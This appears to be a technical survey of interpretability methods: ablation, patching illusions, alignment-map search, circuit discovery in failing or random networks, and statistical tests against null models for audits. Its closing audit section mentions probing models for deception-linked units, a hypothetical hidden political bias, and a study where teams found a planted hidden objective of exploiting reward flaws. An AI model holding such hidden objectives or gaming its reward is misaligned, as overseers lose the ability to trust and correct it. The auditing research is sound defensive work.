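The method removes only what a linear probe can read, and later layers may be able to recover the rest. When the researchers removed information about the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy. If removing a property early in a network has no effect, the network may still use that property later.

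### Selective units and fragile memorizers

Researchers often single out a unit because it responds to one class of input, such as cats. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether such units matter more than others. They measured a unit's selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activity for the class it responds to most, and μ_rest is its average activity for all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8.

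They then ablated units one at a time. In a network that recognized handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers. They measured selectivity only for whole classes, so the results don't show whether the same holds for units that respond to something narrower, such as fur.

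Morcos and colleagues also compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on partly or wholly shuffled ones. They removed units in random order and tracked accuracy on the training images, because networks that have memorized shuffled labels do no better than chance on new images. Accuracy fell faster in the networks trained on shuffled labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same correct labels, the five that generalized worst also lost accuracy faster than the five that generalized best. They suggest that memorizing takes up more of a network's capacity, so a randomly removed unit is more likely to be important.

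A large drop in performance after ablation is poor evidence of a general mechanism, because the drop may be even larger in a network that has only memorized its training data. If removing a circle from a memorizing network raises its training loss, the right comparison is with the effect of removing other directions from the same network.

The result also depends on what replaces the removed activity. Morcos and colleagues set units to zero because setting them to their average did more damage in their image networks. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) recommends the average for transformers, because later parts are adjusted to a component's usual output and zeroing it can make the component look more important than it is. The paper on *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for interpreting reward models, also cautions that zeroing takes activations outside their normal range.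 The disagreement may come from the type of network, since units are often at zero after a ReLU and may rarely be close to their average. Trying both replacements seems sensible.

### Backup pathways

*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) notes that other researchers replicated the finding about selective units, but that removing one unit at a time can mislead when several units do the same job. Similarly, excluding the most place-like units from a vision network hardly affected a probe for position.

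Language models can also compensate for missing parts. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), removing one attention layer while a model recalled facts caused another to have a larger effect on the answer. Attention layers move information between words. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this compensation for individual attention heads, the units of an attention layer, in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of text. Other parts of the model made up for the loss of many heads in later layers, but not completely, so removing one usually still had a small effect.

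Removing a whole group of components can lower accuracy much more than removing them one at a time, so someone who tests them only individually might dismiss them all. In a sorting experiment in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026), removing components from one group individually lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1%, but removing the whole group lowered it by 43.8%.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds such backups by first removing the known parts of a circuit, then ranking the other parts by how much more damage their removal causes than when the circuit was intact. In GPT-2, this recovered a set of backup heads that researchers had already documented.

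Some apparent backups may not be backups. Suppose one part adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and a later part always subtracts a third of whatever the first one adds. Deleting the first part lowers the score by 2 instead of 3, because the later part stops subtracting 1. A backup that added 1 after the deletion would produce the same result. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that a single deletion cannot tell these cases apart. Halving the first part's output could help, because a proportional response would also halve, while a backup that switches on only after a large loss might not respond at all.

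### The dormant-pathway illusion

Swaps can be misleading too. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input. For an input x, its three hidden units are (x, 0, x), and its output is

y = 0 × h₁ − 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The output does not depend on the first unit. The second unit could affect the output, but it is always zero, so it is dormant. Only the third unit carries the input to the output.

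Suppose a researcher suspects that the direction (1, −1, 0) carries the input. Patching along this direction replaces h₁ − h₂ with its value from another run and leaves h₁ + h₂ and h₃ unchanged. In a run on x = 1, the difference and the sum are both 1. In a run on x = 5, the difference is 5. Patching that difference into the run on x = 1 while keeping the sum at 1 sets the first two units to 3 and −2.

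| | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Normal run, x = 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Normal run, x = 5 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First unit patched from x = 5 into x = 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit patched | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction (1, −1, 0) patched | (3, −2, 1) | 5 |

The output changes to 5, as predicted, although patching either unit separately does nothing. Patching the first has no effect because the output doesn't depend on it, and patching the second has no effect because its value never differs between the runs. The patch that changes the output uses the difference in the first unit to set the second to −2, a value it never has in a normal run.

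The direction would also pass tests of necessity and sufficiency. Setting h₁ − h₂ to zero changes the hidden units to (x/2, x/2, x) and makes the output zero for every input. Keeping only this direction gives (x/2, −x/2, 0), and the output is x again.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model had to supply the name "Mary" after reading sentences in which Mary and John go somewhere and John then gives something to the other person. Earlier work had traced how information about the order of the names passes between attention heads. Makelov's team used an automatic search to find a direction that would switch the answer to "John" when they patched it from a sentence with the names in the other order.

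They searched the eighth MLP layer, a block of ordinary hidden units that earlier work had not found important for this task, and the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They measured how much of the gap between the two names' scores each patch removed. At 100% the two scores are equal, and a negative figure means the patch widened the gap.

| | MLP layer | Residual stream |
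|---|---|---|
| Direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction, without the part that has no effect downstream | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

The direction in the MLP layer lost most of its effect without the disconnected part, and patching the whole layer had no useful effect. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect.

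The researchers also repeated the search on an MLP layer with random weights, adding the change its patch produced to the real layer's output. They found a direction with a stronger effect than the one in the trained layer. A search for a direction that changes the answer can therefore give a false positive even when the component has learned nothing.

### The reply to the illusion paper

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. Geiger also co-authored the published version of Makelov et al.'s paper.

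They first argue that the test for disconnected parts also rejects good directions. In the tiny network, the direction (0, 0, 1) is the third unit, which everyone agrees carries the input. The output responds only to changes along (0, −2, 1), and the third unit's component along that line is (0, −0.4, 0.2). Patching the whole direction changes the output from 1 to 5, but patching only this component changes it from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the effect.

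The same calculation for the misleading direction gives 2.6, or 40% of the effect, so it does better on the test than the good direction. Makelov and colleagues' code also rescales these parts to length 1, and then both directions keep their full effect. Either way, the test cannot distinguish the two directions in this example, probably because the output is a single number. A real MLP layer has hundreds of outputs, so the test may work better there.

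Wu and colleagues also point out that the answer depends on how one divides up the network. Written in terms of the misleading direction, the direction (1, 1, 0) and the third unit, the same network computes

x − x + x

The misleading direction really does contribute x in this description, but another direction in the same two units always cancels it.

Wu and colleagues also criticize the experiments. The patch in the MLP layer reversed the model's preference between the names in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a null result. It reduced the gap between the names' scores by 46.7%, but the gap can shrink by half without changing any answer, for example when the probability of "Mary" falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues argue that 46.7% is still a lot for one component, because several heads contribute to the task. In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues searched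 for a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks. Wu and colleagues respond that a direction should be trained on many examples and work on new ones, since one trained on a single pair may just force one answer.

Wu and colleagues seem right about the tiny network and about training on one pair. But the claim that the trained MLP layer does not carry the order of the names doesn't depend on the disputed test. Patching the whole layer failed, and the search succeeded with random weights. In their own search, Wu and colleagues also found hardly any information about name order in that layer.

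The score gap is still worth reporting for a failing network, because a real but weak mechanism might never change the top answer. But it needs to be compared with the gap that the same search finds in a network with random weights.

### Activations outside their normal range

The patch in the tiny network worked by giving a unit a value it never normally has. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is common. On a clock face, 0 is at (1, 0) and 3 is at (0, 1). Taking the first coordinate from 0 and the second from 3 gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle and doesn't represent any number. Grant and colleagues prove that patching individual coordinates will eventually produce such points for almost any shape. They also found that three methods researchers use on real models, including replacing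 activations with an SAE's reconstruction, produced activations outside the normal range.

Some of these changes are harmless, for example if later layers ignore them. Others produce the predicted answer for the wrong reason. In one of their examples, a network has to distinguish two classes, A and B:

- Class A produces the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0).
- Class B produces (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1).

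One unit in the next layer computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and passes on the result only if it is positive. For the four normal activations, the result is 0, 0, −1 and −2, so the unit outputs 0 for all of them.

A common intervention adds the difference between the class averages, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to an example from class B. This turns (0, 0, 1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the silent unit, which no real input activates, now outputs 0.5. The network changes its answer to A, as the researcher predicted, but only because of this unit.

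The same change can also have different effects in different contexts. If the network has an extra output class C, it can classify the altered example as A in one context and C in another. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing interventions in several contexts and reporting how far each one moves activations from their normal range, excluding changes that don't affect later layers. They kept altered activations closer to normal ones without making the interventions less successful, but they have no reliable way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

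### A search for belief geometries in Gemma

In small transformers trained on artificial data, beliefs about hidden states can form a triangle, with one corner for each state. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for similar shapes in Gemma-2-9B, a language model trained on ordinary text. He grouped SAE units with related directions and kept 13 groups whose combined activity fitted a triangle or a tetrahedron. Three random groups of units passed the same screening and served as null controls.

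The first test was whether a position inside the shape predicted the model's next word better than the best single unit in the group. Passing rules out a shape that appears only because different units respond to different kinds of text. Five of the 13 real groups passed, either near the corners or in the interior, and none of the three null groups did.

This difference is weak evidence because there were so few null groups. If five of the 16 groups had passed at random, there would still be a 29% chance that all five were real. The null groups also had 17 to 51 units, while the real groups had 4 to 26, so the shape in a null group had to outperform the best of more units.

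The second test was an intervention. Levinson pushed the activations towards a corner, let Gemma continue the text, and had another language model judge whether the continuation matched that corner's description. He tested only groups whose corners had reasonably recognizable descriptions. Eight real groups qualified, including only one of the five that had passed the prediction test. That group scored 0.419, the highest of all, while the null groups scored between 0.150 and 0.358.

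This group's corners seemed to represent third-person, first-person and second-person text, although the judge could rarely recognize the second-person corner. The group passed the prediction test only near the corners. In the interior, position had an average R² of −0.003, compared with 0.093 for the best single unit. A mixture of beliefs should show up most clearly in the interior, so the group looks more like a few separate categories than a mixture.

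Only one group passed both tests, but the second was never run on the other four that passed the first, so Gemma may still use them. Levinson presents the findings as preliminary. The null groups also came from the trained Gemma, so they do not measure how often the search would find such shapes in an untrained one.

### What it takes to say "used"

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes evidence for a circuit as strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect holds on new examples. That standard is reasonable for claiming to have explained a whole behaviour, but too strict for claiming that a network uses a particular structure. Llama uses a circle to read the month but then does the addition by other means, so the circle alone could not be sufficient.

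A test of use should at least swap one representation for another and predict how the output will change. For the clock, a researcher would move 7 to the positions that other numbers occupy on the circle in real runs, then test the network on sums it has not seen. The predicted answer's score should rise more than the other answers' scores, even if that answer doesn't become the top one.

A dormant pathway can pass that test, so the researcher should also take two runs that differ only in the number, swap the whole component that contains the circle, and check that the effect is in the same direction. In the tiny copying network, patching the first two units together would have exposed the problem, because the output would have stayed at 1.

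The researcher should then repeat the procedure, including any search for the structure, on a component with random weights and with the numbers shuffled. If the predicted answer gains just as much in these controls, the original result is weak evidence of what the network learned.

Removing the circle helps estimate how much the output depends on it, provided the researcher also removes any known backups and compares the effect with that of removing the same number of random directions. But a removal that changes nothing should not outweigh a successful swap, because another part of the network may have compensated for the removal.

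## Causal mapping and circuit search on networks that cannot do the task

Researchers can test whether a network uses a particular part by swapping that part and predicting the new answer. This is a good test if they know which part to swap. Often they don't, so a computer searches for a part whose swaps give the predicted answers. If the search has enough freedom, it can find such a part even in a network that cannot do the task.

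### Matching a network to an algorithm

Suppose a network sees four symbols and must answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. In A A B C, the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the answer is "no". One algorithm computes L (whether the left pair matches) and R (whether the right pair matches), then answers "yes" if L and R are the same.

If the network works this way, some part of it should store L. A researcher can run the network on A A B C, where L is true and R is false, and on D E F F, where L is false and R is true. The answer is "no" both times. Copying L from the second run into the first makes L and R both false, so the algorithm's answer changes to "yes". The researcher then copies the part of the network that supposedly stores L and checks whether the network's answer also changes to "yes".

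Interchange intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy for short, is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree. The test is based on causal abstraction, a framework in which an algorithm describes a network if each of the algorithm's variables corresponds to some part of the network, and changing the variable has the same effect on the answer as changing that part.

A variable such as L may involve many units, so researchers first rewrite a layer's activations in new coordinates with a reversible function called an alignment map. They swap the coordinates that stand for L and convert the result back into activations. The linear maps usually used can only rotate or reflect the activations. A non-linear map, usually a neural network, can also bend and stretch them. The standard method, distributed alignment search, trains the map so that the network gives the algorithm's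 answer after as many swaps as possible. The training rewards the map for producing these answers even if the network never computed L.

### Why a matching map always exists

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves it, if the map between them is unrestricted. The theorem needs a few other assumptions, most of them mild. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer, which the paper proves is almost certain for a transformer with random weights. For every possible answer, each layer must have some activations that lead to it. The network must also have enough units for the algorithm's variables, with one to spare in each layer.

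The proof amounts to numbering the inputs. Because no two inputs have the same activations, a map can turn the activations for input 12 into (12, 12) and those for input 40 into (40, 40). The first coordinate stands for L, and the second is spare. Copying L from input 40 into a run on input 12 then gives (40, 12).

No input produces that pair in a normal run, so the map can convert it back into any activations that are still free. The proof uses activations that make the later layers give the answer the algorithm requires. There are always enough of these, because the pairs are countable, while the activations that lead to a given answer fill a continuous region.

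This map is a lookup table with an entry for every pair of runs. It works on any network that keeps different inputs distinguishable and can produce every answer. As in the dormant-pathway illusion, the swap works by creating activations that no real input produces.

The theorem does not cover failing networks because, without a swap, the map only converts activations into coordinates and back, so the network has to get those answers right by itself. The evidence about failing networks comes from experiments.

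### Random networks that pass the test

Sutter and colleagues trained networks with three 16-unit layers on the equality task, representing each symbol as a list of four numbers. The trained networks got over 99% of answers right. With a linear map, swap accuracy for the algorithm with L and R fell substantially in the third layer, but with a non-linear map it was nearly perfect in every layer. On networks with random weights, the most complex map reached a swap accuracy of over 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

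They also tested language models on the task that Makelov and colleagues had used, in which the model names the person who receives something. The algorithm's one variable recorded whether the giver was named first or second. Of four Pythia models, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights, only the two largest learned the task in training. With random weights, all four reached a swap accuracy of 100%.

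After training, the two small models failed at the task and matched the algorithm less closely than they had with random weights, although they still matched it to some extent. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the models' activations had come to point in similar directions late in training, which made the information harder for the map to use.

If a network guesses when left alone but answers correctly after nearly every swap, the map must be supplying part of the solution, or at least amplifying a signal too weak to decide the answer. Comparing accuracy after swaps with the network's ordinary accuracy is therefore an easy first check. Even with linear maps, accuracy after swaps was sometimes higher than the network's ordinary accuracy.

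One map's training curve also suggests that the map was learning the task. Its error on the random 31-million-weight model stayed flat until about 6,000 training steps and then dropped suddenly, much like the error of a network that groks.

### Limits on the map

One response is to allow only simple maps. Sutter and colleagues tested maps of varying complexity on the 410-million-weight model at different stages of training. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their swap accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance.

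Another experiment had a known right answer. The networks received three pairs of symbols. If P, Q and R record whether each pair matches, the task was to compute

(P and Q) or (Q and R), which equals Q and (P or R)

The two sides are different algorithms, because one computes "P and Q" as an intermediate step and the other computes "P or R". The researchers trained some networks to store the first algorithm's intermediate results in their second layer, and others to store the other algorithm's results there. From that layer on, linear maps matched the built-in algorithm perfectly but matched the other one only about 75% or 65% of the time. With non-linear maps, the difference almost disappeared.

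This is good evidence for linear maps, at least in small networks. Linear maps can still miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form, which is the dilemma in the paper's title. They can also produce false positives, as Makelov and colleagues' search for a linear direction did in a layer with random weights. They therefore need the same test on an untrained copy of the network.

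Testing on new examples also helps. In the main language-model experiment, the training and test sentences differed but could share names. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names, they found no working map for the random 410-million-weight model, even a non-linear one. For the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear one did fairly well. The random network's map had apparently depended on particular names.

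However, testing on new examples cannot detect a map that has learned to do the task itself. In the equality task, the test symbols were new lists of numbers, yet the map for the random network still reached over 80%. A layer's activations contain information about all four symbols, so a powerful enough map can do the comparison itself. In the main equality experiment, the non-linear map had ten layers, while the network it was supposed to explain had three.

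In practice, a map's size also limits how much it can memorize. Sutter and colleagues tried a third algorithm for the equality task, which copies the first symbol and does the rest in a single step. The non-linear map fitted over 99% of 1,000 training swaps, but at most 55% of 1.28 million. The map in the theorem exists, but a real search may fail to find it.

Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang introduced for probes, also suit alignment maps. Sutter and colleagues credit Arora and others with using such a control in 2024.

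### Many circuits in one network

A circuit search can also give several incompatible answers for the same network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with two hidden layers of three units, trained on exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for the researchers to try every circuit, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly on their own. The researchers labelled each unit in a circuit with a logical operation that fitted its activity. On average, 536 sets of labels worked for each circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

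They also started from algorithms and looked for matching units. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Both versions matched the network with perfect swap accuracy, with 159 such matches in total.

Some of these explanations differ less than the totals suggest. In a similar network, one unit receives input from two others. The first computes NAND, which is 0 only if both inputs are 1, and the second computes NOR, which is 1 only if both inputs are 0. The paper's list of valid labels for the receiving unit includes both "either of the two" and "copy of the first". These labels give different outputs only when NAND is 0 and NOR is 1, which never happens. But the two versions of XOR compute different intermediate values, so better labelling would remove only part of the problem.

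The median number of explanations, counted as labelled circuits, rose from 38 to 910,000 as Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two units to five. No network had exactly one explanation. Training the same network on several logical operations reduced the number, though adding more than four operations made little further difference.

They also found several explanations in networks with random weights that happened to compute a logical operation. An untrained network can therefore have many perfect explanations, but these networks are not examples of structure in failing networks because they solved the task, though only by luck.

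Méloux and colleagues suggest that having several explanations of the same network may not matter if the goal is to predict or control it. That seems right as long as the explanations agree on every input and intervention of interest. If two circuits agree only on the examples used to find them, a researcher needs to know which one matches the network's computation on other examples.

### Circuits that differ without working differently

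The same thing happens in language models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in five Pythia models. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words and then A B C, and must answer D. The researchers sorted the words into four groups, from rare to common. For each model, they ran an automatic circuit search three times on each group and three times on a mixture, which gave 75 circuits.

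The circuits seemed to show that the models copied rare and common words differently. Circuits from the same group overlapped slightly more than circuits from different groups, and in the four larger models, the circuits for rare words had more connections.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then took the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those found for only one group. The average improvement on the other conditions was 81% to 97% as large as the improvement on that group's words, whereas specialized connections should have helped mainly with that group. They call this phantom specialization.

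Much of the variation came from the search. In the largest model, only 21–27% of a condition's connections appeared in all three runs, but circuits from one run worked about equally well on another run's data. In the four larger models, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuit's accuracy. A single search can therefore return many connections that the behaviour does not require.

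A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers score it. A strict test keeps only the connections that the search selected. A looser test keeps every outgoing connection from any part with at least one selected connection. The looser test raised accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points, so a circuit can appear to work because of connections that are not in it.

The four larger models got at least 93% of the copying questions right, and the smallest got 30–67%, far above chance. These results therefore show that a real mechanism can have many apparent circuits, but not how often a search finds a circuit in a model that cannot copy.

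### Pruning towards a chosen answer

A search can produce a circuit for a task the network never learned. Some researchers train weight-sparse transformers, in which most of the weights are zero, to make circuits smaller and easier to read. They then prune the network by searching for the smallest set of units that still gives the right answers on one task when all other units are ablated.

In one such network, about ten units were enough to continue sentences about Leo with "he" and sentences about Rita with "she". The same method also found a circuit of about 30 units that was over 95% accurate on a nonsense rule, which requires "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Training on simple stories would not teach a network this rule, so the circuit is a false positive as an account of what the network does.

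Even with only 1,000 units to choose from, pruning can select from about 10⁵⁷ possible sets of 30. Some of the chosen units may really detect whether a name is male or female. If so, pruning only has to find other units that turn this signal into the required words.

Layer normalization makes the search easier because it scales up the little activity that remains after pruning. A few units that push weakly towards a word can then determine the answer. Holding the scale at its value in the complete network led to much larger circuits for the same performance.

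Pruned circuits can also fail where the complete network succeeds. One task required the pronoun for the first of two people, and every pruning example had one man and one woman. A circuit could therefore use only the second person's gender and output the opposite pronoun. When both people were men or both were women, the complete network gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%. Many of the 77 circuits that had done well on the pruning examples gave it a probability close to zero, so they were using a shortcut that the complete network did not rely on.

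### Strict tests and random circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed three strict tests of a circuit:

- The circuit and the complete model should be equally likely to outperform each other on a random example.
- After removal of the circuit, the performance of what remains should be statistically independent of the original model's performance.
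- Every connection in the circuit should matter more than connections on a random path added to it.

Two circuits built into networks by hand passed all three tests. Of four circuits discovered in trained transformers, the one for continuing repeated text passed the second and third tests, and the one for completing computer documentation passed only the third. The other two, for identifying who receives something and for choosing a later year, passed none.

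The circuits still have some value despite these failures. With enough examples, the first test will reject a circuit that is slightly but consistently worse than the model. Shi and colleagues found that the discovered circuits were far from random subnetworks, and that removing 20% of the connections from two of them barely changed how well they approximated the model.

They also designed a more flexible test of whether a circuit matches the model better than most random circuits do. This test is useful for circuits proposed from theory, but it is too easy for circuits found by a search. All 75 of Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits beat 100 random sets of connections of the same size, but the random sets did not have to form a path from input to output. A search that tries many options will usually beat a random choice, and the pronoun circuit for nonsense answers would probably have done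 so too. Running the same search on a network with random weights is a fairer comparison, and it is also the basis of a statistical test against random networks.

### Real capacity in random layers

A circuit found in a random network can be real rather than an artifact of the search. Zhong and Andreas showed in 2024 that transformers with random intermediate layers can learn several tasks, including modular addition, ordinary addition and checking whether brackets balance, when training adjusts only the embeddings and the output layer.

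The trained parts could not do modular addition by themselves. An embedding depends on one number at a time, and the output layer only adds up weighted activations. Consider four sums modulo 12:

- 0 + 0 = 0 and 6 + 6 = 0
- 0 + 6 = 6 and 6 + 0 = 6

The score for the answer 6 minus the score for the answer 0 must be negative for both sums in the first line and positive for both in the second. If each number added its own contribution to this difference, the differences would have the same total in both lines, because each line has one 0 and one 6 in first position and one of each in second position. The random layers must therefore combine the two numbers, because no other part of the network can.

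An alignment map reads a layer that already contains information about the whole input, so it can combine the pieces itself and use the later layers only to produce the answer. To test this, a researcher could train a map of the same size to predict the algorithm's answer directly from the activations of the two runs, without the later layers. If that map were just as accurate, a high swap accuracy would be weak evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

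Pruning falls between these two cases. The selected units are the same for every input, so a pruned circuit that works on new inputs must do the computation with the network's own weights. Pruning alone can even make image networks with random weights perform well. The complete network contains the pruned circuit but may not use it, because the removed units also affect the answer. To test whether it does, a researcher has to make the swaps in the complete network and compare the results with those from the pruned one.

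Repeating the search with arbitrary answers as the target can also help, provided the researcher uses the same settings and tests the result on new examples. If this search does as well as the one for the real answers, success mostly reflects how flexible the search is. In the pronoun example, the arbitrary answers required about three times as many units as the real ones, so the small size of the real circuit was still some evidence that the network had learned to match pronouns to names.

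Capacity also depends on how the numbers enter the network. In Zhong and Andreas's networks, training had to find embeddings that suited the particular random layers. Before that training, the layers could have supported addition with the right embeddings, but the network had no working mechanism for it. A researcher estimating a false-positive rate should therefore count such an untrained network as lacking the mechanism.

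## What a finding of structure is worth in an audit

In an audit, investigators check an AI model for hidden or unwanted behaviours, often before its developer releases it. They study the model's answers, and some also look inside it with probes and SAEs. If they find a structure that matches a worrying theory, it is weaker evidence for that theory the more often the same method finds such structures in models that lack the mechanism the theory proposes.

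### The salmon and the random language model

The dead salmon scanned in 2009 seemed to respond to people's emotions because standard analyses of brain scans tested thousands of small volumes for activity without correcting for the number of tests. With so many tests, some volumes were almost bound to pass by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a demonstration that uses BERT with random weights and 300 film-review sentences. A probe on its activations, averaged over the words of each sentence, predicted sentiment better than chance. Several principal components also correlated with the sentiment labels at the 5% significance threshold.

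The comparison with the salmon is imperfect because a random BERT receives the words of the review, while a dead fish's brain contains no information about photographs. Correcting for the number of tests makes the salmon finding disappear, but it would not remove the probe's success, which may be real. The researchers therefore need to compare the trained network with random networks instead of with guessing.

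The paper's appendix turns this comparison into a statistical test:

1. Choose a score for the finding, such as a probe's accuracy on new examples, and compute it for the trained network.
2. Make B null models, for example by re-randomizing all the weights.
3. Run the same method on each null model, including any training of probes, and compute its score.
4. Compute p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1).

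The researchers used 20 null models, which is barely enough for one test. If none of them matches the trained network, p is 1/21, or 4.8%, just below the usual 5% threshold. A single match raises it to 9.5%. Testing all 12 layers of BERT with the simplest correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, would require at least 239 null models.

On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies, though the difference tended to grow in later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random copies, and the effect sizes were much smaller than when the baseline was always guessing the most common tag.

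The third experiment used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M, a small language model. The null models kept the trained embeddings. The final layers of the trained model beat them by about 25 standard deviations, so some findings do pass the test. The embeddings alone beat guessing by about 100 standard deviations, but that figure is for a different layer, so the drop from 100 to 25 does not measure the effect of the stricter comparison.

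One lucky random network is enough to make a layer fail the test, so the sentiment result doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. Passing the test is also weak evidence of a mechanism. The paper calls correcting such artifacts "a very low bar for interpretability".

### From a false-positive rate to a probability

A p-value is not the probability that a model contains the mechanism. To estimate that, an auditor also needs to know how common the mechanism is and how often the method detects it.

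Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 out of 100 models contain some mechanism and that a method detects it in 18 of them, or 90%. If the method's false-positive rate is 80%, it also reports the mechanism in 64 of the other 80 models. Only 18 of the 82 positive results are then correct, so a positive result raises the probability that a model contains the mechanism from 20% to 22%. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the method produces only four false positives, and the probability rises to 18/22, or 82%.

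| False-positive rate | Probability after a positive result | Probability after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 22% | 11% |
| 40% | 36% | 4% |
| 14% | 62% | 3% |
| 5% | 82% | 3% |
| 1% | 96% | 2% |

In the first row, the negative result is more informative. If a method finds circles nearly everywhere, an auditor learns little when it finds one, but has some reason for doubt when it doesn't.

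The starting probability matters just as much. If one model in 1,000 had the mechanism, a positive result from the method with a 5% false-positive rate would raise the probability to only 1.8%.

Testing more candidates produces more false positives. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 SAE units for a connection with deception, at a threshold that 5% of unrelated units pass. If no unit is related to deception, about 50 will still pass. If ten are related and the test detects nine of them, about 58 units will pass, and only about 15% of those will be related to deception.

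Dividing the threshold by 1,000 would fix this, but the appendix's test would then need 19,999 null models, because p can't be lower than 1/(B + 1) with B null models. It takes much less compute to repeat the whole search on each null model and compare the best unit in the real model with the best unit in each null model, because 19 null models are then enough to reach 5%.

### How many failing networks it takes

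An auditor needs to test a method on 59 failing networks that lack the mechanism, with no false positives, to conclude with 95% confidence that its false-positive rate is below 5%. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of n networks in a row giving no false positives would be 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1% for 58 networks and 4.8% for 59. If one network gives a false positive, the auditor needs 93 networks in total. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 networks with no false positives.

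Smaller samples leave the false-positive rate more uncertain. Twenty clean results are compatible with a rate of up to 14%, and three, as in Levinson's search for belief geometries, are compatible with a rate of up to 63%.

These limits apply only to networks like the ones in the sample. Training 59 small networks that fail at modular addition takes little compute, but an auditor cannot train dozens of copies of a large language model. It would also often be unclear how to make a copy fail at the behaviour in question while keeping everything else the same.

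### Substitutes for failed copies

Auditors can instead compare the model with others that already exist or are easier to make. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model has a hidden bias against AI regulation and finds a group of SAE units that respond to it as a topic.

| Comparison | What it can rule out as the source | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Re-randomized weights | The architecture, the input text and the flexibility of the method | Anything the model learned, including ordinary knowledge of regulation |
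| Early checkpoint | Anything the model had already learned by then | Everything it learned later, whether or not it relates to the bias |
| Base model, from before fine-tuning | Pretraining | Other effects of fine-tuning, such as more talk about AI |
| Matched model, trained the same way but without the bias | The rest of fine-tuning | Chance differences between training runs |

Re-randomized copies need no training, so it is practical to make 59 of them even for a large model. However, they rule out the least, because a random network might have a unit for the word "regulation" but would not have learned what regulation is. Almost any real knowledge would therefore look suspicious in comparison.

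An auditor can use an early checkpoint as a null model only if the developer kept one, and it may not be a clean one. A network can form a mechanism long before its accuracy rises, so a checkpoint that still fails at the task may already contain structure that is part of that mechanism. A series of checkpoints is more informative because an auditor can see whether the structure and the behaviour develop together.

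Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should study models as products of a training process. They give the example of units that respond to a single class of input, which once seemed a promising way to understand networks. Researchers later found that these units harmed performance, and a 2023 study explained them as leftovers from early training. A successful model can therefore contain structure that it really learned but that no longer helps it.

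In work that followed circuits across checkpoints and model sizes, the general mechanisms stayed consistent, but the individual neurons changed considerably. An auditor who checks only the same unit in a matched model could therefore miss the same structure in other units, and should repeat the whole search instead.

Matched models come closest to what the auditor needs. They are practical to train if the behaviour comes from a short fine-tuning stage, but not if it comes from pretraining. The auditor needs several, because a single pair will differ in many ways by chance.

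The suspected model may use the structure even if it also appears in the comparison model. Fine-tuning could connect existing knowledge of AI regulation to a new bias without changing the units that represent the topic.

### What audits have measured

Researchers test auditing methods by planting a behaviour in a model and asking people or AI agents to find it. In one such test, by Marks and others in 2025, three of four teams found a hidden objective that involved exploiting flaws in the model's reward. This gives a detection rate, but estimating the false-positive rate would require some teams to unknowingly audit a model with no hidden objective.

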